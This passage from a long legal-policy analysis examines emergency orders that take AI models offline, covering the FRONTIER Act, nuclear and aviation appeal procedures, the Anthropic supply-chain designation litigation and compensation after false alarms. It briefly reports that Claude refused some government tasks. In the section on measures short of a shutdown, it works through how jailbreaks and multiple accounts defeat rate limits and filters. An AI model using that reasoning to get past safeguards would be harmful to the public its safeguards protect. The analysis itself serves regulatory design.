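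The worked example favours the developer on the risk of error. If a single positive test is wrong 73% of the time, a chance to reply could prevent many mistakes. Test results are mostly documents, like Eldridge's medical reports, so the developer could reply in writing rather than at a trial if it had the prompts, the outputs and the grading method. A dispute over whether staff had misled officials, as in the Cruise case, would depend more on the honesty of witnesses and might need a live hearing.

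The government's interest could outweigh all this if the danger was immediate. A 48-hour reply period would add little work for officials but might give attackers that much more time to act. If a working recipe for a nerve agent was spreading online, a court would probably let officials act at once and hear the developer in the following days. If the flaw had been known for a month, officials would find it much harder to explain why they could not wait two more days.

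Judge Lin applied *Mathews* in much this way when she reviewed the Pentagon's actions. She accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, and gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But a general appeal to national security was not enough. Without a specific need for urgency, the Pentagon had to notify Anthropic, disclose the unclassified material it relied on, and allow at least a written reply before acting. She also noted in her Northern District of California order that the government later filed its entire record publicly, which made it hard to argue that secrecy had prevented earlier notice.

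The D.C. Circuit reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the majority rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, and had given it a chance to contest the decision afterwards.

The two rulings concerned different laws and orders, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Hegseth had made a formal finding of an "urgent national security interest" for the exclusion that the Washington court reviewed. The orders before Lin went further, requiring every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and military contractors to end all dealings with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still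 open in November.

Neither case involved taking a model away from the public. The government has wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, so a ban on selling to everyone should need at least as much justification as a decision not to buy. The June order was such a ban, and Lin's reasoning would have raised the question of whether officials could have shown Anthropic their evidence first. They spent much of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models, so they had time to send it. Anthropic would then have needed more than 90 minutes to run the same code through other models, but perhaps no more than a day or two.

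## Design choices compared: trigger, proof, scope, review and expiry

The US Constitution requires a minimum of fair procedure, but legislators still have to decide how much evidence an official needs to issue an order, how soon someone must review it and when it expires.

| Regime | Who makes the finding | What triggers effect | Proof needed | Notice first | Does a challenge suspend it? | First review | Expiry |
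|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | Commerce Department | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence | No proof of actual diversion | No | Only if the Under Secretary agrees | Under Secretary, no firm deadline | None |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary view, then "adequate evidence" | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | No | The Secretary, within 30 days of a request | 45 days at most |
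| AI Kill Switch Act order | Secretary of Homeland Security | A dangerous incident outside testing | No stated standard | Not required | Only if a court agrees | The Secretary, within five days of a petition | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority | A breach the company has not corrected | An evaluation that finds a breach | Normally 10 working days | Depends on national law | The Commission, within six months, if there is an objection | The authority sets it |
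| EU interim measures | European Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage | Prima facie breach | Not in urgent cases | Only if a court agrees | The Commission, promptly | None |
| California driverless cars | DMV | Imminent hazard, misrepresented safety information or an open recall | The DMV's judgement | No | No | The DMV, within 21 days of a request | None |
| British prohibition notice | Safety inspector | Risk of serious personal injury | Inspector's belief, then "more likely than not" | No | Only if the tribunal agrees | Employment tribunal, often after months | None |
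| Construction adjudication | Private adjudicator | The adjudicator's decision | Enough to persuade the adjudicator | Yes, both sides argue first | No | Court or arbitrator, afresh | A final ruling or settlement |

Five of the eight have no expiry date, and all five let an official act on a belief or a first look at the evidence. This is a poor combination because orders made on weak evidence are the most likely to need ending.

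### What each choice trades

If officials must wait for an incident before issuing an order, investigators have something they can check, but somebody may already have been hurt. Officials who can act on risk alone can move sooner, but they are relying on a forecast. Requiring a breach of the rules gives companies the clearest warning, since they can read the rules in advance, but it prevents officials from acting on a danger that no rule covers.

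An order based on weak evidence does less damage if it is short, narrow or quickly reviewed. Suppose 70% of the orders based on a certain kind of evidence are mistaken. If each order shuts a service down for 45 days, it wrongly removes 31.5 days of service on average. A review that caught every mistake on day 5 would cut that to 3.5 days. Blocking only a tenth of the service for the full 45 days would have about the same effect.

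Officials can also strengthen the evidence while an order is in force. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department demand an extra assessment of the largest developers to "reproduce or validate" a finding. The department could do this before replacing a provisional order with a final one, but the bill does not require it to.

A reviewer inside the agency already has the file and can answer within days, but may be reluctant to overrule a colleague or superior. An outside tribunal is more likely to give the company a fair hearing, but its ruling may come too late to help. Legislators can reduce the delay by giving the tribunal a short deadline and a narrow question to decide.

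A fixed expiry stops a mistaken order from continuing through neglect, because an official must act to extend it. But whoever sets the date has to guess how long a repair will take. If a developer needs 60 days to retrain a model and the Secretary misses the 45-day deadline under the FRONTIER Act, the model could return with the fault still in it. Renewable orders work better, provided each renewal requires fresh evidence.

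Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which would go to congressional committees within three days. Leaving a provisional order unpublished could stop attackers from learning about a flaw before the developer fixes it, but it would also make it harder for outside experts to point out a mistake.

### Challenging immediate effect under US nuclear rules

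The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally lets a company challenge an order before it takes effect. But it can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the recipient can then ask for a full hearing and an earlier ruling on whether the order should apply in the meantime.

To get the earlier ruling, the recipient must file a motion arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence. It must attach supporting evidence and file the motion no later than its answer to the order, which is normally due within 20 days. NRC staff have five days to respond. The presiding officer can hear witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents at this stage.

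Under NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), a recipient who files a motion challenging an order's immediate effect must first produce evidence, but NRC staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that immediate effect is warranted. The presiding officer should generally rule within 15 days and cannot suspend the order while considering the motion.

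"Adequate evidence" here means trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. The NRC compares it to probable cause, the standard American police must meet to arrest someone. If courts read the phrase the same way in the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would not have to show that the danger was "more likely than not".

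If the recipient wins, the presiding officer must refer the ruling to the Commission, and the order stays in force until the Commission acts. If the recipient loses, the ruling is the agency's final decision on immediate effect.

Joseph Shea, a vice president at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company, won such a ruling in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). NRC staff had accused Shea of deliberately dismissing an employee for raising concerns about the workplace, and on 24 August 2020 they banned Shea from NRC-licensed work for five years. Shea challenged the ban's immediate effect on 22 September. Six weeks later, on 3 November, the board ruled that the staff lacked adequate evidence that Shea knew the dismissal was prohibited. It added that this ruling did not affect whether it would uphold the ban after a full hearing.

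That hearing probably became unnecessary, because NRC staff later withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct in the TVA case, along with related actions against two individuals. The early ruling had therefore identified a weak case. NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*, which records the withdrawal, does not name the two individuals, but Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness* identifies those the NRC had cited as Shea and a manager, Erin Henderson.

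In January 2006, the NRC banned David Geisen, a former employee at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for five years with immediate effect. Geisen never asked for an early ruling, and the board did not decide the case until August 2009, when more than two-thirds of the ban had passed.

### The five-day ruling on aviation emergencies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend or revoke a pilot's or airline's certificate if it thinks there is an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, hears appeals. In 2000, Congress gave the NTSB the power to review the FAA's finding that an emergency exists, after a public outcry over the FAA's grounding of the airshow pilot Bob Hoover.

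The aviation rules in the eCFR set these time limits, and NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, updated in February 2026, confirms the main ones.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Pilot or airline asks for a ruling on the emergency | Two days after receiving the order |
| FAA replies | Two days after service of the request |
| Judge rules on the emergency | Five days after the NTSB receives the request |
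| Pilot or airline appeals against the order itself | 10 days after service of the order |
| Judge hears that appeal | 30 days after the NTSB receives the appeal |
| NTSB completes the whole case | 60 days |

For the five-day ruling, the judge assumes the FAA's factual allegations are true and decides whether suspending the order would probably compromise aviation safety. The judge holds no hearing, but each side can submit evidence about the urgency. If the judge finds no emergency, the pilot can fly during the appeal. Otherwise the pilot stays grounded and can give up the accelerated timetable to get more time to prepare. Neither side can appeal the five-day ruling.

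The NTSB's five-day review separates urgency from the correctness of the charges more completely than the nuclear procedure, in which the presiding officer also looks at the evidence behind the charges. Five days is too short for a trial, and according to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), the board did not want the review to become a dispute over facts that a judge would soon hear in full.

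Pilots' and operators' groups objected that a review means little if nobody can dispute the facts. The Transport Workers Union wanted the FAA to show that it would probably win the case, as someone seeking a temporary court order might have to. The NTSB kept the assumption that the FAA's factual claims are true, but wrote the right to submit evidence about urgency into the rule.

Early results support the objectors. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* counted 24 requests for review up to October 2000. The judge rejected all of them, six on procedural grounds and 18 after considering whether there was an emergency. In one case, the FAA had taken about five months to act after a flight dispatcher sent it proof of her training. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order because he had to assume that she might be unqualified.

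These 24 requests came from the first six months of the procedure, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. The NTSB later described a successful request from a pilot whom the FAA accused of leaving a random drug test early. The pilot had paid for another test at the same place within about three hours and passed it. The judge could treat the accusation as true and still conclude that the pilot was no immediate danger.

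The FAA's underlying case can also fail, as it did in 2009, when the NTSB found the emergency case against the airline Air Trek unsupported. A judge who had to assume the FAA's facts were true could not have corrected such a mistake in the five-day review, though the fast timetable for the main appeal limits the damage.

GAO found that the FAA used emergency orders in 3,742 of the 137,506 enforcement cases it closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997, or about 3%. Their share of actions against certificates rose from 10% in 1990 to an average of nearly 20% a year afterwards, partly because the FAA had begun handling less serious cases in other ways. The rise therefore does not prove overuse.

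Officials may also declare an emergency to get procedural advantages. *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB*, an opinion piece from the pilots' association AOPA, accuses the FAA of using emergency revocations to get round a rule against stale complaints. AOPA represents people the FAA regulates, but the incentive the piece describes is real. The eCFR also excludes some orders from emergency review, including certain revocations after serious drug convictions.

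### Measures short of a shutdown

Under the U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider requiring developers to have graduated controls. These include restricting a capability, slowing responses or access, switching to an earlier version, and shutting the model down. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

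| Measure | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict one capability | A filter for the dangerous requests, or a way to disconnect a tool | Users may get past the filter |
| Restrict a user group | Reliable records of who is using each account | People can borrow or steal accounts |
| Slow access | Limits that cover linked accounts as well as single ones | One answer may be enough to do harm |
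| Revert to an earlier version | A saved model with its safeguards, and servers to run it | The earlier version may have the same flaw |
| Shut down completely | Control over every server running the model | Everyone loses the service |

Disconnecting a tool is usually more dependable than filtering requests, because a clever prompt cannot restore a model's ability to run code or reach the internet. But disconnecting tools doesn't stop a model from writing dangerous instructions for a person to follow, so the developer has to rely on filters for that.

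A developer can restrict who uses a model only if it has the right information about its users. It can easily limit access to approved companies if it already knows which accounts belong to them, but it cannot suddenly exclude foreign nationals if it has never checked nationality, as Anthropic found in June. The FRONTIER Act would also let an order cover particular channels of access. For example, the Secretary could close the interface other companies' software uses to call a model but leave the public chatbot running.

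Slowing access works best against harms that need many requests, such as automated hacking. It is little use if a single successful answer contains everything the attacker needs. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, and the developer limits each account to 10 attempts a day. An attacker with one account still has a 40% chance of succeeding on the first day, and an attacker with 10 accounts has a 99% chance.

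Going back to an earlier version lets users keep a working service, but the developer must have saved the old model, its filters and its settings, and business customers' software must still work with it. Someone should also run the evaluator's test on the old version first, because if it fails in the same way, the switch would inconvenience users without protecting anyone.

To shut a model down completely, a developer has to close the login page and also stop the model from running, because AI agents may still be working on tasks that users started earlier. If cloud companies host copies, the developer needs a way to stop those too. No developer can switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to use an audit, data from the system, an inspection or another forensic review to verify that a company had carried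 out an order.

### One finding under two procedures

Suppose that in six of 40 attempts, an evaluator gets a chatbot to give usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and a regulator immediately takes the chatbot offline. The developer would have a good answer if it could show that the evaluator's automated grader had mistaken harmless laboratory advice for instructions. It would also have a good answer if it accepted the finding but showed that it has since blocked all virology questions and that the block holds up under testing.

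Suppose the developer challenges the order on day 2.

| Developer's answer | Nuclear procedure | Aviation procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The grader was wrong | The presiding officer can lift immediate effect around day 17, but the order stays in force until the Commission acts | The judge assumes the finding is true, so this answer has to wait for the hearing, due by day 32 |
| The danger is now blocked | The developer can argue that the order no longer needs immediate effect, with a ruling around day 17 | The judge can suspend the order by day 7 |

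In principle, the nuclear procedure is better for a developer with proof that the finding is wrong. But if the presiding officer took six weeks, as the board did in Shea's case, the first ruling would come on day 44. The aviation judge would have held a full hearing by then. A firm deadline for the main hearing may therefore protect a wrongly accused developer better than an early review with no deadline.

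The aviation procedure is better for a developer that has contained the danger, because the developer gets a quick ruling without having to prove the evaluator wrong. The judge would need technical help to decide within five days whether the virology block was good enough, and might refuse to take the risk.

Neither procedure expressly lets the judge replace the order with a milder one while the dispute continues. That option would be valuable for AI because most users could get their service back before anyone had settled whether the grader was right. For example, the judge could restore the chatbot on day 7 but require the developer to keep virology questions blocked until the hearing.

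## What an order can and cannot settle when nobody has ruled on the finding

An order can take a model offline within hours, whether or not the finding behind it is correct. The order may expire, or the developer may fix the model or make a deal, before anyone rules on the finding.

### Obeying an order is not an admission

A developer can obey an order without conceding that the finding was right. In June Anthropic took both models offline and published its objections the same evening. Its compliance was weak evidence of what it believed, because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

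Fixing the model can be riskier for the developer. Suppose a regulator orders a new chemistry filter, and then someone who was injured before the filter existed sues. American federal courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, since that would discourage repairs. But some courts make an exception when the government ordered the repair, because the company had no choice. A jury might therefore hear about the filter even though nobody had ruled on the order.

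### When a court cannot ask whether the order was valid

Under section 8(k)(5) of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the validity of a final order "may not be reexamined" in an enforcement case. If a developer thinks a final order is mistaken and leaves its model running for three days, the Attorney General could seek up to $30 million in penalties. The developer could not defend itself by proving that the evaluator's grader had misread harmless answers. It would have to challenge the order in a separate case and comply in the meantime.

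The clause mentions only final orders, but courts generally could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The developer would then have to use the same separate case.

The judge in an enforcement case would still have to decide whether the order bound the defendant. Orders would cover a developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone, possibly including a cloud company, who knew of the order and worked with them on the restricted activity. The two sides might also dispute whether a new model was trained "in substantial part" on the restricted one. If the government won on these points, it would have proved that the defendant broke the order, but not that the model was dangerous.

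The bar has a sensible purpose, which is to stop companies from disobeying first and arguing later. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a similar bar in a criminal case about wartime price controls, because the sellers could have challenged the controls in a separate court. A developer under a final order would have that opportunity, but one under a provisional order might never get it, so prosecuting a breach of a provisional order would be harder to justify on this reasoning.

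### When an order ends before a judge can rule

US federal courts decide only live disputes. If an order has ended and a ruling would change nothing for the parties, the case is *moot*, and the court dismisses it without deciding who was right. A claim for money usually keeps a case from becoming moot, but section 8 gives the developer no such claim.

Disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review" are an exception. A dispute qualifies if the order was too short for a court to finish reviewing it and there is a reasonable expectation that the same party will face the same kind of order again. A 90-day order should easily meet the first condition, since the Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short.

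The second condition is harder to meet. The government could point out that the FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. That rule is meant to protect developers, but it could help keep their cases out of court. A developer would do better to identify a legal question that could arise with any of its models, such as the meaning of "imminent".

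The exception to mootness would not help if a provisional order reached its 45-day limit and no final order followed, because the bill itself then denies the court the power to review the order.

Courts are more suspicious when officials withdraw an order themselves, because the officials could reimpose it once the case is over. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over his placement on the No Fly List, although the government had removed him years earlier. Lutnick expressly kept the power to reimpose the June controls, so Legion might have been able to continue its case after he withdrew them. But Legion dropped the case, and no court considered whether it could have continued.

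### What a negotiated return leaves behind

The June dispute ended with a new classifier and a set of commitments, which give the next developer little guidance. If Google received a similar order, it would not know whether it could defend itself by showing that weaker models had the same ability. It would know what Lutnick accepted from Anthropic, but a later Secretary could demand more.

A settlement also reflects bargaining power. A company with one product and two months of cash may accept conditions that a judge would have struck down, and officials may then treat those conditions as normal.

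The FRONTIER Act would leave a somewhat fuller record. The Secretary would have to publish a written explanation when lifting an order, with redactions if necessary, and report to congressional committees at least twice a year on every order and hearing. The public might first learn of a provisional order when the Secretary lifted it. If the order lapsed, the Secretary would not have to publish anything.

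### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The courts did review the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but the review came late and the courts disagreed with each other. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms, and nobody had tested Claude and found it unsafe to use. Anthropic itself argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

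The department made two designations, each under a different law. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one law go directly to the appeals court in Washington, while Anthropic could challenge the other designation before Judge Lin in California.

| Date in 2026 | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for review |
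| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the designation | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses a stay |
| 27 August | Lin rules the designation unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the other designation, 2–1 |

The designation under review in Washington took effect in March, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review. If that period began in early March, it ended several weeks before the court ruled.

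The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order, in which the judges expressly left the merits for later. They accepted that Anthropic's financial losses would be irreparable, because it could not recover them even if it won, but gave more weight to the military's needs. They agreed to hear the case quickly and ruled five and a half months later.

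The two courts also gave different weight to similar evidence. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, but later dropped the claim. In the Northern District of California, Lin concluded that the only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", based largely on the company's criticism of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

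The D.C. Circuit majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. Lin had considered one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Each court could be right about the law it applied. The law in Lin's case requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the other case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. But a contractor will not get a clear answer from the two rulings on whether Claude endangers military systems.

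Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the other is still in force and defence contractors must comply with it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government said it planned to appeal Lin's ruling.

In Washington, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

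The Washington court took 200 days from Anthropic's petition to its ruling. At that pace, a 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act would expire 110 days before the ruling unless the Secretary renewed it. Lin's first injunction took 17 days, so a trial court can act much faster.

### Who pays when a finding is wrong

In May 2011, during a deadly outbreak of E. coli in northern Germany, Hamburg's health minister announced that tests had found the bacteria on Spanish cucumbers. *EHEC germs on Spanish cucumbers do not correspond to the pathogen type*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, reports that further tests on four samples did not find the strain that was making people ill. Investigators traced the outbreak, which killed 53 people, to sprouts grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. Hamburg had found real contamination but wrongly linked it to the outbreak. An AI evaluator could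 similarly find a real jailbreak but misjudge the danger it poses.

Sales collapsed across Europe. Spanish trade bodies, which were seeking compensation, put their losses at €200 million a week (Just Food, 2011). *Ministers tell Brussels to increase E. coli aid pledge* (Willis) gives an estimate of about €417 million for producers across the EU. The cucumber announcement did not cause all the losses, since federal agencies had also advised people in northern Germany not to eat raw tomatoes, cucumbers or lettuce.

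The EU offered farmers aid within weeks. EUbusiness' *EU votes EUR 210m for bacteria-hit farmers* reports that the EU initially capped payments at half the usual price, and that Spain voted against the package. By late July governments had raised the total to €227 million, including almost €71 million for Spain, according to Agence Europe's *E.coli* (2011). On the industry's estimates, Spain's share covered about two and a half days of lost sales. The money came from the EU's farm budget, so Hamburg did not bear the cost of its mistake.

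The courts took much longer. Frunet, a Spanish cooperative, sued Hamburg for €2.3 million. The city's health office said its warning was reasonable given what it knew at the time. In a statement quoted by Medindia, it added, "Protecting health comes before economic interests of companies." Food Safety News' *German Court* (2015) reports that a Hamburg court ruled in Frunet's favour but left the amount to be decided later.

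The city said it would appeal, then settled in 2017. A court spokesperson put the payments to Frunet and another company at €400,000 to €700,000 each, according to The Seaside Gazette's *Hamburg pays out over pepinos* (2017). Frunet therefore received between 17% and 30% of its claim, six years after the announcement, and had to pay most of the costs of the main case.

The EU could pay quickly because farmers only had to show what they had withdrawn from the market, and nobody had to decide whether Hamburg was at fault. A similar fund for AI could pay part of a suspended developer's losses before anyone ruled on the finding. If a model earned $5 million a day, covering half the revenue lost in a 45-day suspension would cost about $113 million. Some of that money would go to developers whose models really were dangerous. Limiting the fund to small companies would reduce the cost and help those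 least able to survive a mistaken suspension.

Without a fund, an American developer might struggle to recover any of its losses. Food Safety News describes a US case in which tomato growers sought $40 million after officials wrongly linked tomatoes to a salmonella outbreak in 2008. The judge ruled that a food safety warning was not a "regulatory taking", meaning a restriction so severe that the government must pay for it. A developer could argue that an order binds it, while a warning only discourages customers. That argument is stronger than the growers' was, but a court might still hold that the government need not compensate a developer when it acts to prevent a danger.

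The developer might instead sue the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed IVO from most claims over a catastrophe it failed to prevent. That protection does not appear to cover claims for sales lost to a false alarm, though the bill does not create a right to sue for those losses either. An IVO might therefore hesitate to raise an alarm it is unsure about, even though it could lose its licence for missing a real weakness.

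### What an order cannot reach

If a developer has published a model's weights, an order can stop it from distributing more copies but cannot recall those already downloaded. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order covers only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them, so someone with no ties to the developer who ran an old copy on their own would probably not be bound. Models that others had trained on the restricted model's outputs before the order would also not be covered, unless the Secretary named them.

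Anyone can check whether a public chatbot is offline, but not easily whether the company's engineers are still using the model internally. The bill would require large developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, so a 45-day order could begin and end between two reports. The Under Secretary for AI Security could require an extra IVO assessment of the largest developers. At smaller companies, officials might have to rely on the developer's word or on an employee who reported a breach without legal protection from dismissal.

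National borders limit orders too. Italy could keep ChatGPT from Italians but not from anyone else. The US government has wider reach over American companies, as users abroad found in June, but it would have much less power over a foreign developer with no American staff or assets. Attackers could switch to such a developer's model.

### What a late ruling is still worth

By the time anyone rules on a finding, the developer has often changed or replaced the model. A ruling in December that a chatbot's safeguards were inadequate in March does not establish whether the December version is safe. The reviewers may also be unable to test the March version, although the Chevron case shows how useful later tests can be when the evidence survives.

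A late ruling can still influence what officials do next time. After the German outbreak, two vegetable producers sued over the federal advice against eating certain vegetables raw. The Berlin courts found the advice lawful, partly because the agencies had made clear how uncertain they were. The case ended in 2015, when the advice was long out of date, but BfR's president welcomed the rulings as support for its policy of giving provisional advice and said it would do so again in future crises.

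Rulings would also help officials learn how often they are wrong. Suppose the Secretary issues ten orders in three years, and every developer installs a fix without asking for a hearing. The Secretary might assume that all ten were justified. If independent experts found that four were not, the Secretary would have good reason to ask for stronger evidence next time, although with only ten cases the long-run error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The experts could also identify faulty tests before evaluators used them on another model.

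A developer may want a ruling to restore its reputation, even if it can't recover any money. Frunet's sales manager told Food Safety News that publicly blaming a company can destroy it "in seconds". Customers may also be slow to return to a model that officials have called a catastrophic risk.

Congress could have a panel of technical experts outside the Commerce Department rule on every expired order, perhaps within six months of the order. Federal courts could not do this because they would dismiss moot cases. The developer would have to preserve the model, its classifiers and its settings, and the evaluator its prompts and results.

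Such reviews could make developers less willing to settle, since experts might later announce that their models had been dangerous. They could also occupy experts who may be needed for newer threats. A short review would be enough for an order that blocked one kind of request for a week. A full shutdown would justify a longer one, because the losses are already so large that a few months of expert work would add little to them, and the ruling could help officials avoid another mistaken shutdown.
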